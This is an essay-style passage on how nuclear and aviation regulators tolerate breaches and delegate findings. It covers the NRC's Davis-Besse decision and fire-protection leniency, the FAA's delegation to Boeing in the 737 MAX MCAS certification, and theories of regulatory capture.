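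Inspectors also have a reason to err towards caution, because people will blame them for an accident but not for a safe reactor that nobody built. Fingleton describes this as a system that punishes failure and cannot reward success. Calfee and Craswell showed that uncertainty about a legal standard can also lead firms to take too much care without any prompting from inspectors.

But vagueness cannot explain every complaint about caution. The industry also dislikes ONR's pass-or-fail test for the population around a proposed reactor, even though developers can work out the result themselves. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) explains that the formula counts people in one-kilometre bands out to 30 kilometres, gives more weight to those who live closer, and compares the results with fixed benchmarks.

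Fingleton's best-known example, the fish protection measures on which Hinkley Point C has spent £700 million, does not involve a reasonable-effort standard either. The measures arose under conservation law, which requires a developer to remove all reasonable scientific doubt about harm to a protected site. Modelling by EDF, the developer, suggests that they would save 0.083 salmon a year, along with 528 twaite shad, or perhaps fewer than 100. EDF knows that it must meet a very high standard of proof, and it objects to how high that standard is.

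Clearer wording would have helped the designers of the boiling water reactor, who could not have known that inspectors would judge their fuel pool by the lifting limit at Sizewell B. It would not help a developer whose site fails the population test, because that developer has to persuade the government that the benchmark is too strict.

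## Decisions not to enforce

Even a clear duty has little effect if the regulator lets firms break it. When a regulator uses its enforcement discretion to give an estuary plant until spring to replace a cracked flood gate, the plant remains in breach of its licence. The regulator could instead end the breach by granting an exemption for that gate, amending the licence so that the plant can do without it, or granting a waiver that lifts the requirement until a new gate arrives. If an inspector notes the crack and nobody follows it up, the regulator has neglected the breach rather than decided not to enforce.

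Unless a regulator records its decision not to enforce, outsiders cannot tell discretion from neglect, because in both cases they see a violation and no penalty. Exemptions and amendments leave a clearer record. In December 1982 the NRC told staff in one region not to cite users of radioactive materials for breaking licence commitments that went beyond its general guidance. It reversed that instruction in June 1983. According to the NRC's *Enforcement of License Conditions in Material Licenses*, a licensee that wants relief from a commitment should apply for an amendment, and staff should enforce the commitment unless complying with it would be unsafe.

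### Why courts rarely intervene

American courts seldom review a regulator's decision not to act on a breach. In the leading case, prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for failing to require its approval of the drugs, according to ELR's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FDA, holding that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce unless Congress has shown that it meant to limit the agency's discretion and has provided meaningful standards for doing so.

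Justice Rehnquist gave practical reasons for the presumption. An agency cannot pursue every breach, and it knows better than a judge how to use its staff and which cases it is likely to win. He added that an agency that declines to act is not using its coercive powers against anyone. The Court left open whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties.

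Other kinds of inaction are easier to challenge. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court reviewed an agency's refusal to make a rule. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA* contrasts *Massachusetts* with *Heckler* and notes that the Court has never given complete guidelines for reviewing inaction. Sunstein's *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) identified several grounds on which courts could still review a failure to enforce.

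A utility that the NRC fines can challenge the fine in court. A neighbour who thinks the NRC should have fined the utility can petition the agency to act, but courts normally treat a refusal as unreviewable. Auditors and inspectors general are therefore the main check on leniency. They can demand an explanation and publish criticism, but they cannot order a plant to close.

### Notices of enforcement discretion

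The NRC has a formal procedure for tolerating some licence breaches. Suppose a reactor has two emergency diesel generators and one fails. The licence allows the reactor to run on one generator for 72 hours and then requires a shutdown, but the repair will take 80 hours. Shutting down a reactor also carries some risk, so running for eight more hours with one generator may be the safer choice.

The operator asks the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion before the 72 hours expire. It must justify the request on safety grounds and assess the breach's significance and potential consequences, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules*. If time is short, it can make its case orally and follow up in writing. If NRC staff decide that the request meets specific safety criteria, they can agree not to enforce the condition for a specified period. The NRC acknowledges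 in its guidance that the plant will violate its licence during that time. An operator that needs a lasting change must apply for a licence amendment.

In May 1994 the NRC found that its staff had applied the policy inconsistently, and set up a team to review it. The procedure now covers operating reactors, except those under special NRC oversight for long shutdowns.

Most leniency happens outside this procedure. The NRC can issue notices of violation, fines and orders, and it normally grades violations from level IV (least serious) to level I (most serious). For level IV violations, inspectors usually record the breach and the planned repair without issuing a citation, according to the NRC's enforcement manual. Under an older edition of the manual, plants had to correct minor violations, but the NRC took no enforcement action over them and did not normally describe them in inspection reports.

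EFMR, a critic of the NRC, complains in its slides *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* that the NRC does a formal analysis before it issues one of these notices but none before it accepts other breaches. This is too sweeping, since the NRC rates the risk of its inspection findings, but those ratings do not determine how long a plant may leave a breach uncorrected.

### The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse

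In spring 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in several nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The cracks ran around the tubes, so a nozzle could break off and let cooling water escape. In August the NRC issued a bulletin asking operators of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Among the reactors most at risk, only Davis-Besse in Ohio and one other had no plan to meet that date, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

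FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut the plant for refuelling on 31 March 2002. The licence allowed no leakage from this part of the reactor, and the NRC had good reason to suspect a breach. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. But NRC staff believed that to order a shutdown for breach of the licence they needed direct proof of a leak, which nobody could get while the plant was running. They instead drafted an order on the ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist.

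The staff sent the draft to the NRC's commissioners on 21 November 2001. At the end of the month, the staff asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. The next day the company offered to shut down by 16 February, lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One official told GAO that the temperature change would have little effect in seven weeks and that he considered the measures "window dressing". NRC staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but learned after approving the delay that the operator would also have other duties.

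The NRC also relied on a calculation of the risk of core damage. Its staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance each year that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of coolant, and used FirstEnergy's estimate that such an accident had a 1 in 370 chance of damaging the reactor's core. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 a year or, in proportion, about 1 in 140,000 for seven weeks, though the NRC's own figure was 1 in 200,000. Its guidance on relaxing licence conditions suggested that any risk above 1 in 2 million was unacceptable.

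NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. GAO's consultants thought the risk estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion. They also thought it was so uncertain that its value was questionable.

FirstEnergy shut the plant down on 16 February 2002, and on 7 March it found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC did not let the plant restart until March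 2004.

### The dispute over the NRC's reasons

The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported on the decision in December 2002. He found that the delay stemmed "in large part" from a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC appeared to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough.

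Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected both findings on behalf of the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He replied that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern prevented the plant from running until 16 February. The bulletin had allowed plants to justify a later date, and the inspection found cracks of the size and type that the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to condemn the decision over corrosion that nobody at the NRC had known about. He also denied that the order would have required absolute proof. The staff would have had to establish a leak only for an order based on a breach of the no-leakage condition.

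A critique published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, draws the opposite conclusion from the same inspection, arguing that it vindicated the staff who wanted the plant shut. The inspection shows that the staff predicted the cracks well, but not that seven more weeks of operation were an acceptable risk. Meserve was right to separate what the NRC knew from what it learned later, but the possibility of corrosion was not new. In an internal memo of 1994, the NRC had concluded that coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle could corrode the lid, though the agency thought this would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength.

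The NRC's weakest point was its record-keeping. In September 2001 its staff concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five safety principles they were using. GAO found no record of how the company's offer changed that conclusion, or of the meeting at which the NRC decided to allow the delay. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its reasons until December 2002. Meserve conceded that the staff should have documented them earlier.

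The most serious charge, that the NRC had tried to save FirstEnergy money, also remained unresolved because the record was missing. Under the 1987 ruling on backfitting, the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. GAO found no evidence in the NRC's files to support or refute the charge.

In April 2005 the NRC proposed fining the company $5.45 million, then the largest fine in the agency's history. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million in return for deferred prosecution. It accepted that the government could prove the subsidiary's employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay.

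The NRC had complained that GAO's report ignored how heavily the agency must rely on licensees for complete and accurate information. The false statements lend that complaint some support, but the NRC's own inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and had seen it clogging the plant's air monitors. They did not recognise what the acid could mean, and they did not fully report it to colleagues who might have understood.

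### Temporary fire precautions that lasted for years

The NRC's leniency over fire protection lasted much longer and involved many more plants. On 22 March 1975, a worker testing for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008), the fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including over 600 that were important to safety. It impaired the cooling systems and prevented operators from monitoring the reactor normally.

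The NRC responded in 1980 with detailed rules for protecting the equipment needed to shut down a reactor. A plant with two sets of safety cables in one area had three main options. It could separate them with a barrier that would withstand fire for three hours. It could use a one-hour barrier if it also installed fire detectors and automatic sprinklers. Or it could install the detectors and sprinklers and keep the two sets more than 20 feet apart, with nothing combustible between them.

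An inspector could check these requirements far more easily than a duty to take reasonable care, but many older plants could not meet them. By 2001 the NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions to plants that could show another way of shutting down safely. Many exemptions let workers do by hand what protected cables would have done automatically, such as stopping a faulty pump. One site relied on 584 of these manual actions, which the NRC had approved through 15 exemptions.

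Other plants used manual actions without an exemption. Some operators told GAO that NRC officials had approved theirs orally, while others had copied actions that the NRC had approved in similar situations. Inspectors may have let these actions pass because they thought them safe, although the NRC held that they broke the rules. In 2005 the NRC proposed to legalise reliable manual actions in areas with detectors and automatic sprinklers. It withdrew the proposal a year later, partly because the industry objected to the cost of the sprinklers, and gave plants until March 2009 to obtain exemptions or make changes.

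Plants also took temporary precautions while they waited to repair or replace equipment, usually a fire watch, in which workers patrol or stay in an area to look for signs of fire. Many began after tests showed that materials wrapped around safety cables could not resist fire for as long as the rules required. One plant kept its fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in its fire barriers. NRC guidance called for prompt repairs but set no time limit.

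The NRC stopped enforcing one requirement across the industry. Fire can cause short circuits that start or stop safety equipment, and in the late 1990s plants identified problems that several simultaneous short circuits could cause. The NRC suspended enforcement in 1998 because it was unclear how plants should deal with these problems, and it stopped the related inspections in 2000. Industry tests in 2001 showed that simultaneous malfunctions could be fairly likely under some conditions, but inspections did not resume until 2005. The NRC endorsed guidance in 2009 and gave plants until November 2012 to apply it.

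GAO recommended in 2008 that the NRC define how long plants could rely on temporary precautions. The NRC (2008) replied that its inspections showed existing precautions provided adequate protection. According to the online record for GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, the NRC acknowledged that long-term use was "less than ideal" but set no limit, and in April 2009 it declared the recommendation closed. The NRC could point out that no fire since Browns Ferry had threatened a US reactor's ability to shut down safely. But serious fires are rare, so this record cannot show that the temporary precautions were as good as the missing barriers.

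Since 2004 the NRC had also allowed plants to comply by adopting a standard based on the risk of fire in each part of the plant, which could make many exemptions and manual actions unnecessary. Plants that chose to switch received enforcement discretion while they did the analysis. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) reports that 47 of the country's 104 reactors were switching. The NRC tied each plant's discretion to the date by which the plant had promised to apply for its licence amendment, and expected to decide every application by 2016. A plant that abandoned the switch would have to meet the old rules or obtain exemptions from them.

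The NRC had more difficulty ending temporary precautions at the other plants. The number of plant areas that had relied on them for more than 18 months rose between June and December 2011. Officials thought work on the short-circuit problem explained the rise, but they had not checked. In April 2012 they expected the number to fall after the November deadline, but by August they were no longer sure.

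The choice between detailed rules and risk analysis may soon extend well beyond fire protection. In 2026 the NRC proposed its largest update to reactor licensing in decades. Its chairman said the update would remove "unnecessary conservatism", and Power Magazine reported that it includes risk-informed alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements.

### Persuasion first

Leniency can still make plants safer. The NRC accepted that some older plants would gain little safety from strict compliance with the fire rules, and the money spent on compliance might do more good elsewhere. An operator that expects a fine for every fault it reports also has less reason to look for faults.

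In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite make the best-known argument for starting gently. They argue that a regulator should begin with persuasion, then use warnings, fines and finally the loss of the licence if a firm does not cooperate. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. Punishing at once antagonises firms that were willing to comply, but uncooperative firms can exploit a regulator that never punishes.

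Persuasion works in this model because firms know that penalties may follow if they don't comply. Suppose delaying a repair saves a firm $1 million and a forced shutdown would cost it $30 million. The firm does better to make the repair if it thinks delaying carries more than a 1 in 30 chance of a shutdown. A regulator could therefore secure many repairs while closing very few plants.

The NRC has a similar range of sanctions but by 2004 had rarely used the most severe. It had ordered an operating power plant to shut down only once in 28 years, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. Such rare use could mean that the threat was effective, or that plants had little to fear. FirstEnergy did improve its offer within a day of learning that the Davis-Besse order had reached the commissioners. But the head of the NRC's reactor office told the Inspector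 General that he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve replied that no senior member of staff recalled him raising such doubts, and that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date.

A responsive regulator also has to know which firms are cooperating. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer while the corrosion was probably spreading, so it inspected Davis-Besse less. It later found that the company had put production ahead of safety. For more than a decade, mainly because of cost, FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have made the nozzles easier to inspect. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that cooperation could bring regulators too close to firms, and proposed giving public interest groups access to the same information and a place in the negotiations.

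### When leniency becomes drift

Leniency is defensible when the regulator gives a reason, sets an end date, requires measures that compensate for the breach, and publishes all three. Otherwise, a temporary decision can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

The regulator has to write down its reason at the time it decides not to enforce. An explanation written a year later, as at Davis-Besse, may leave out considerations that influenced the decision, and nobody can check whether it does.

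An end date matters because small risks add up. At a risk of 1 in 18,500 a year, each seven-week renewal of the NRC's permission to Davis-Besse would have added only about 1 in 140,000, but five years of renewals would have added about 1 in 3,700. The date also needs a justification. The Inspector General found that the NRC had chosen 31 December for practical reasons, without a scientific basis, and that its staff could not explain why it was safer than 1 January. The staff could have calculated the date from the most risk they were willing to accept. At the same annual risk, Davis-Besse would have reached the guidance figure of 1 in 2 million in about three and a half days.

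The compensating measures must address the danger the breach creates. Suppose a defective fire wrap would protect a cable for 20 minutes, and a worker walks past once an hour. If a fire starts at a random moment and no alarm sounds, the worker has a one-in-three chance of arriving before the wrap fails. A continuous watch would do better, but only if the worker has no other duties, unlike the operator FirstEnergy proposed to assign at Davis-Besse.

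Publishing a decision not to enforce matters most when courts will not review it, because outsiders have no other way to check it. GAO had asked the NRC for a central database of exemptions, temporary precautions and manual actions. The database the NRC completed in December 2009 covered fire protection exemptions. Outsiders could use it to find where the NRC had formally excused plants from the rules, but not where it was tolerating violations.

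## Delegated certification in aviation

At Davis-Besse the NRC depended on the plant's owner for information, but its own staff decided how long the reactor could run. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees make many regulatory decisions on its behalf.

An airliner needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate approves the design of a model, and a production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building it. An airworthiness certificate confirms that each aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate.

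To obtain a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA which regulations apply. It then writes certification plans listing the tests and analyses it will use to show compliance. Someone must find that the evidence for each requirement shows compliance. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, that person may belong to a unit inside the company. Boeing, for example, employs the members of its unit, but they represent the FAA when they make a finding.

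### Why the FAA delegates

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work because it gives them access to more expertise, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. Without delegation, the regulator would also need a very large staff. Boeing's delegated certification unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. If those engineers had only checked the unit's work, they would have had about four working days a year for each of its members.

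Replacing the unit with 1,500 federal employees, at an assumed $200,000 each, would cost $300 million a year for one manufacturer. The FAA could recover that money from Boeing, as the NRC recovers most of its costs from its licensees. Expertise is harder to replace, because the engineers who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it.

Delegation differs from self-regulation because the FAA writes the standards, chooses which findings to keep, supervises the unit and can revoke its authority. But the FAA can choose those findings well only if it knows which parts of a design are new or dangerous. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes, and that Boeing did not flag the most important one on the 737 MAX.

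### What MCAS did

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. The size and position of the MAX's engines affected its handling. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, this software automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

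The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on only one. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts both accidents.

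Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended the system to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update the certification plans, or some of the safety documents it sent the FAA, to describe the low-speed extension.

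### How Boeing judged the hazard

Aircraft engineers classify a possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. Boeing classed an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", so its probability had to be no more than 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

To meet a limit of 1 in 10 million per hour, Boeing multiplied the probability of an MCAS malfunction by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. MCAS could therefore pass even if it malfunctioned once in 10,000 hours, since 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 is 1 in 10 million. The review team said that this was not the industry's standard approach, and that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant to help choose flight tests. If Boeing had classed the malfunction as catastrophic, the limit would have been about 1 in a billion.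 A design that relied on one sensor would also have been ruled out, because no single failure could have been allowed to cause the malfunction.

Boeing based the classification on the assumption that a pilot would take one second to notice the malfunction and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move only 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilot took more than about nine seconds, the stabiliser would move the full 2.5 degrees. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one of Boeing's own test pilots took over 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test and was not required to.

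The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and are told how long to wait before correcting it. An airline pilot on a routine flight does not expect a malfunction. The review team found no study that supported the figure, and traced three of the four seconds to guidance from the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Manufacturers had to justify their assumption only if they allowed less than one second for pilots to notice the problem.

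Critics of reasonable-effort standards want published benchmarks that an outsider can check. The aviation industry had such a benchmark in this case, and anyone could have confirmed that Boeing used it. But the benchmark was a precise number without good evidence behind it, because nobody had tested it on the pilots who would have to meet it.

### Which findings Boeing's staff made

The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's unit. By 2016 Boeing's share of the certification work had reached 87%, including the flight-control and stabiliser plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated those too. The review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

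Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had spread its description across many documents, often revisions of papers for the previous model, and had briefed groups that were not in contact with one another. An FAA engineer could not have learned from these documents which sensor MCAS relied on or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, but the summary omitted some important assumptions and came too late to influence the design.

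The review team thought FAA engineers would probably have asked for a special analysis if they had known the details, because no aircraft rule covered using the stabiliser to change how the controls felt. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

Another gap did not depend on who made the findings. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA's rules focus on the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. The angle sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review, even though they could affect MCAS, which was new software. The team recommended that the FAA also examine unchanged parts that could affect a change.

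### A compliant aircraft and 346 deaths

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification complied with FAA regulations. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in a 2021 audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The House committee's staff argued that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months proved the system "fundamentally flawed". The review team was more measured but also warned that meeting every rule does not ensure safety when complex systems can interact in ways the rules do not cover.

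Its detailed findings raise a further doubt about whether the aircraft complied. Boeing never assessed MCAS against the rule that trained crews must be able to use the installed equipment safely. The team also thought MCAS might belong to a category of system that should not operate by mistake after a single failure. If so, it did not meet the FAA's guidance.

"Compliant" therefore meant that the people authorised to make the findings, many of whom worked for the applicant, had made them. An outsider could check that they had signed, but not whether the evidence justified their findings.

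### Capture, staffing or concealment

The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed regulatory capture. It reported that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts on other design questions at Boeing's urging. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 49% believed safety concerns would not be addressed. A separate Senate Commerce Committee investigation, opened by the committee's Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the aircraft.

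This is serious evidence that Boeing had influence over the FAA, but weaker evidence that this influence affected the approval of MCAS. Few people at the FAA understood MCAS well enough to raise objections that managers could overrule.

A shortage of staff explains more of that ignorance. The FAA's Boeing office had two technical employees for each aircraft programme, some of them new to the work, and the same engineers had to review documents and supervise Boeing's unit. An office in that position has a strong reason to delegate documents it had meant to keep, but it still chooses which ones. The Inspector General found that the FAA had no risk-based method of overseeing the unit, and the review team could not establish how the agency decided what its staff should see. With more engineers, the office might have reviewed more documents and still missed the important ones.

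Concealment is the best-supported explanation for what the FAA did not know about MCAS. In June 2013 a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid extra certification work and pilot training. In 2016 someone in the same group of representatives raised a concern about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but it never reached the FAA. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that decides on training was not fully aware of it. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that part of the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, whom a jury later acquitted.

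In the four months after the first crash, the FAA knew what MCAS could do, so concealment does not explain why it let the aircraft keep flying. It ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, but did not ground the aircraft until 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Delegation also made concealment easier. Members of Boeing's unit had to try to settle problems within the unit, and so within the company seeking approval, before involving the FAA's experts. They could call the FAA for technical clarification, but had to summarize the conversation for the unit. In interviews, the FAA had found signs of undue pressure on unit members.

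### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed concealment most directly. Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA safety-critical information even where the FAA has delegated the finding. This includes the operation and possible failures of any system that, like MCAS, can alter the flight path without a pilot's command.

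The Act also bars the FAA from delegating certain safety findings until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. Under that rule, an FAA employee would have had to examine the four-second figure. The FAA must approve new members of a design unit, and a manager who interferes with the unit's work faces civil penalties.

The members still work for the manufacturer and depend on it for their pay and promotion. In February 2021, two months after the Act passed, the Inspector General found that Boeing's unit was not structured to give its staff adequate independence. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) responded by urging the FAA to carry out the Act without delay. One of the Inspector General's 14 recommendations was to update the rule on modified aircraft, under which the angle sensors had escaped review. The Inspector General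 still listed that recommendation as open in June 2026.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died, and the pilots landed safely.

Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets nearby, then closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. The design was not at fault. Nobody recorded the removal, as required, so nothing prompted an inspector to check the bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision for removing parts. It also found that the FAA had contributed by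 failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems with the same process.

| | MCAS | Door plug |
|---|---|---|
| Approval concerned | Type certificate | Production and airworthiness certificates |
| Fault | Every aircraft matched a dangerous design | One aircraft did not match a sound design |
| What a better check would have examined | Boeing's assumptions about sensors and pilots | Boeing's records of work in the factory |

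Delegation cannot be blamed for the door plug failure in the way it can for MCAS, because the FAA itself certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft. The agency had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019. When the FAA certified this aircraft, before its delivery in autumn 2023, interior panels would have hidden the missing bolts. Inspectors could have caught the mistake only earlier, by examining how the factory recorded its work, so having the FAA issue the certificate did little to prevent it.

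### What the FAA has handed back

Boeing lost its authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue them for all new aircraft of both types from 20 July.

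The FAA justified the decision by comparing the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates with the weeks when the agency did. Over eight months, it had seen similar production quality in both. The trial was sensible because the same factory was building the same models throughout. If Boeing's staff had been passing aircraft that FAA inspectors would have rejected, the findings might have differed. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, so it had every reason to be careful. The announcement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large a difference the trial could have detected.

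The decision covers only whether each finished aircraft matches its approved design. It does not show whether Boeing's engineers can be trusted to judge a new design, which was the power at issue with MCAS. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the authorisation for Boeing's unit for three years. It says it will keep auditing Boeing's production and use the time its inspectors save to look for problems earlier in the process. The door-plug mistake occurred at that earlier stage, so the change could improve safety if the inspectors do move there.

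### Aviation's safety record

Defenders of delegation can point to a strong safety record. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing advanced AI along the lines of FAA type certification, calls the FAA's process "remarkably successful", citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count predates the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people but was not caused by a failure of aircraft certification. It also excludes the 346 people killed in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because they were flying on foreign airlines.

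A worldwide average can also hide a dangerous new model. Suppose airliners make 40 million flights a year and have one fatal crash per 2.5 million flights, or 16 a year. A new model that made 250,000 of those flights at ten times the average risk would crash about once a year. The total would rise only from 16 to about 17, well within normal year-to-year variation.

Flying has been very safe under extensive delegation, but the safety record doesn't separate delegation's contribution from those of pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and the investigation of past accidents. There is also no obvious comparison, because most other authorities delegate too. The review team concluded that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved, which the FAA did not do on the MAX.

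## Regulatory capture

The accusation of capture that congressional staff made over the approval of the 737 MAX is an old one. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to lean further towards the railroads' view with age. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have repeatedly cited this letter as evidence of capture, although it records only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

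The letter influenced the political scientist Marver Bernstein, who described a life cycle of agencies in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). A new agency begins with public support and a sense of mission. The public then loses interest but the industry does not, so the agency comes to rely on the firms for cooperation and political backing, and in old age it mainly protects them.

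In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit from the start, so an agency does not need to age before it serves the industry it regulates. His examples included truck weight limits and occupational licences, which can hold back competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

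ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler borrowed his mechanism from Mancur Olson, who held that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a lax safety rule saves each of five firms £20 million and costs each of 10 million households £15. In total, the households lose £150 million and the firms gain only £100 million. But each firm would spend £1 million on lobbying, while few people would give up an afternoon to save £15.

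In Bernstein's cycle, agencies move only towards capture, and in Stigler's theory, regulated firms nearly always win. Weingast (1978) tested both ideas against a model in which politicians steer agencies towards whatever wins votes. In this model, producers dominate an agency once voters stop caring about its work, but a captured agency can revive if voters start caring again, which a major accident can make them do.

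### What counts as proof

Under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, capture is a consistent or repeated shift in regulation away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture must give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest to the industry's benefit. They must also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

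A rule's benefit to the industry does not prove capture. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal standard on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that they valued the standard because its cost kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard could also have survived because American institutions make any rule hard to change, or because the public supported it.

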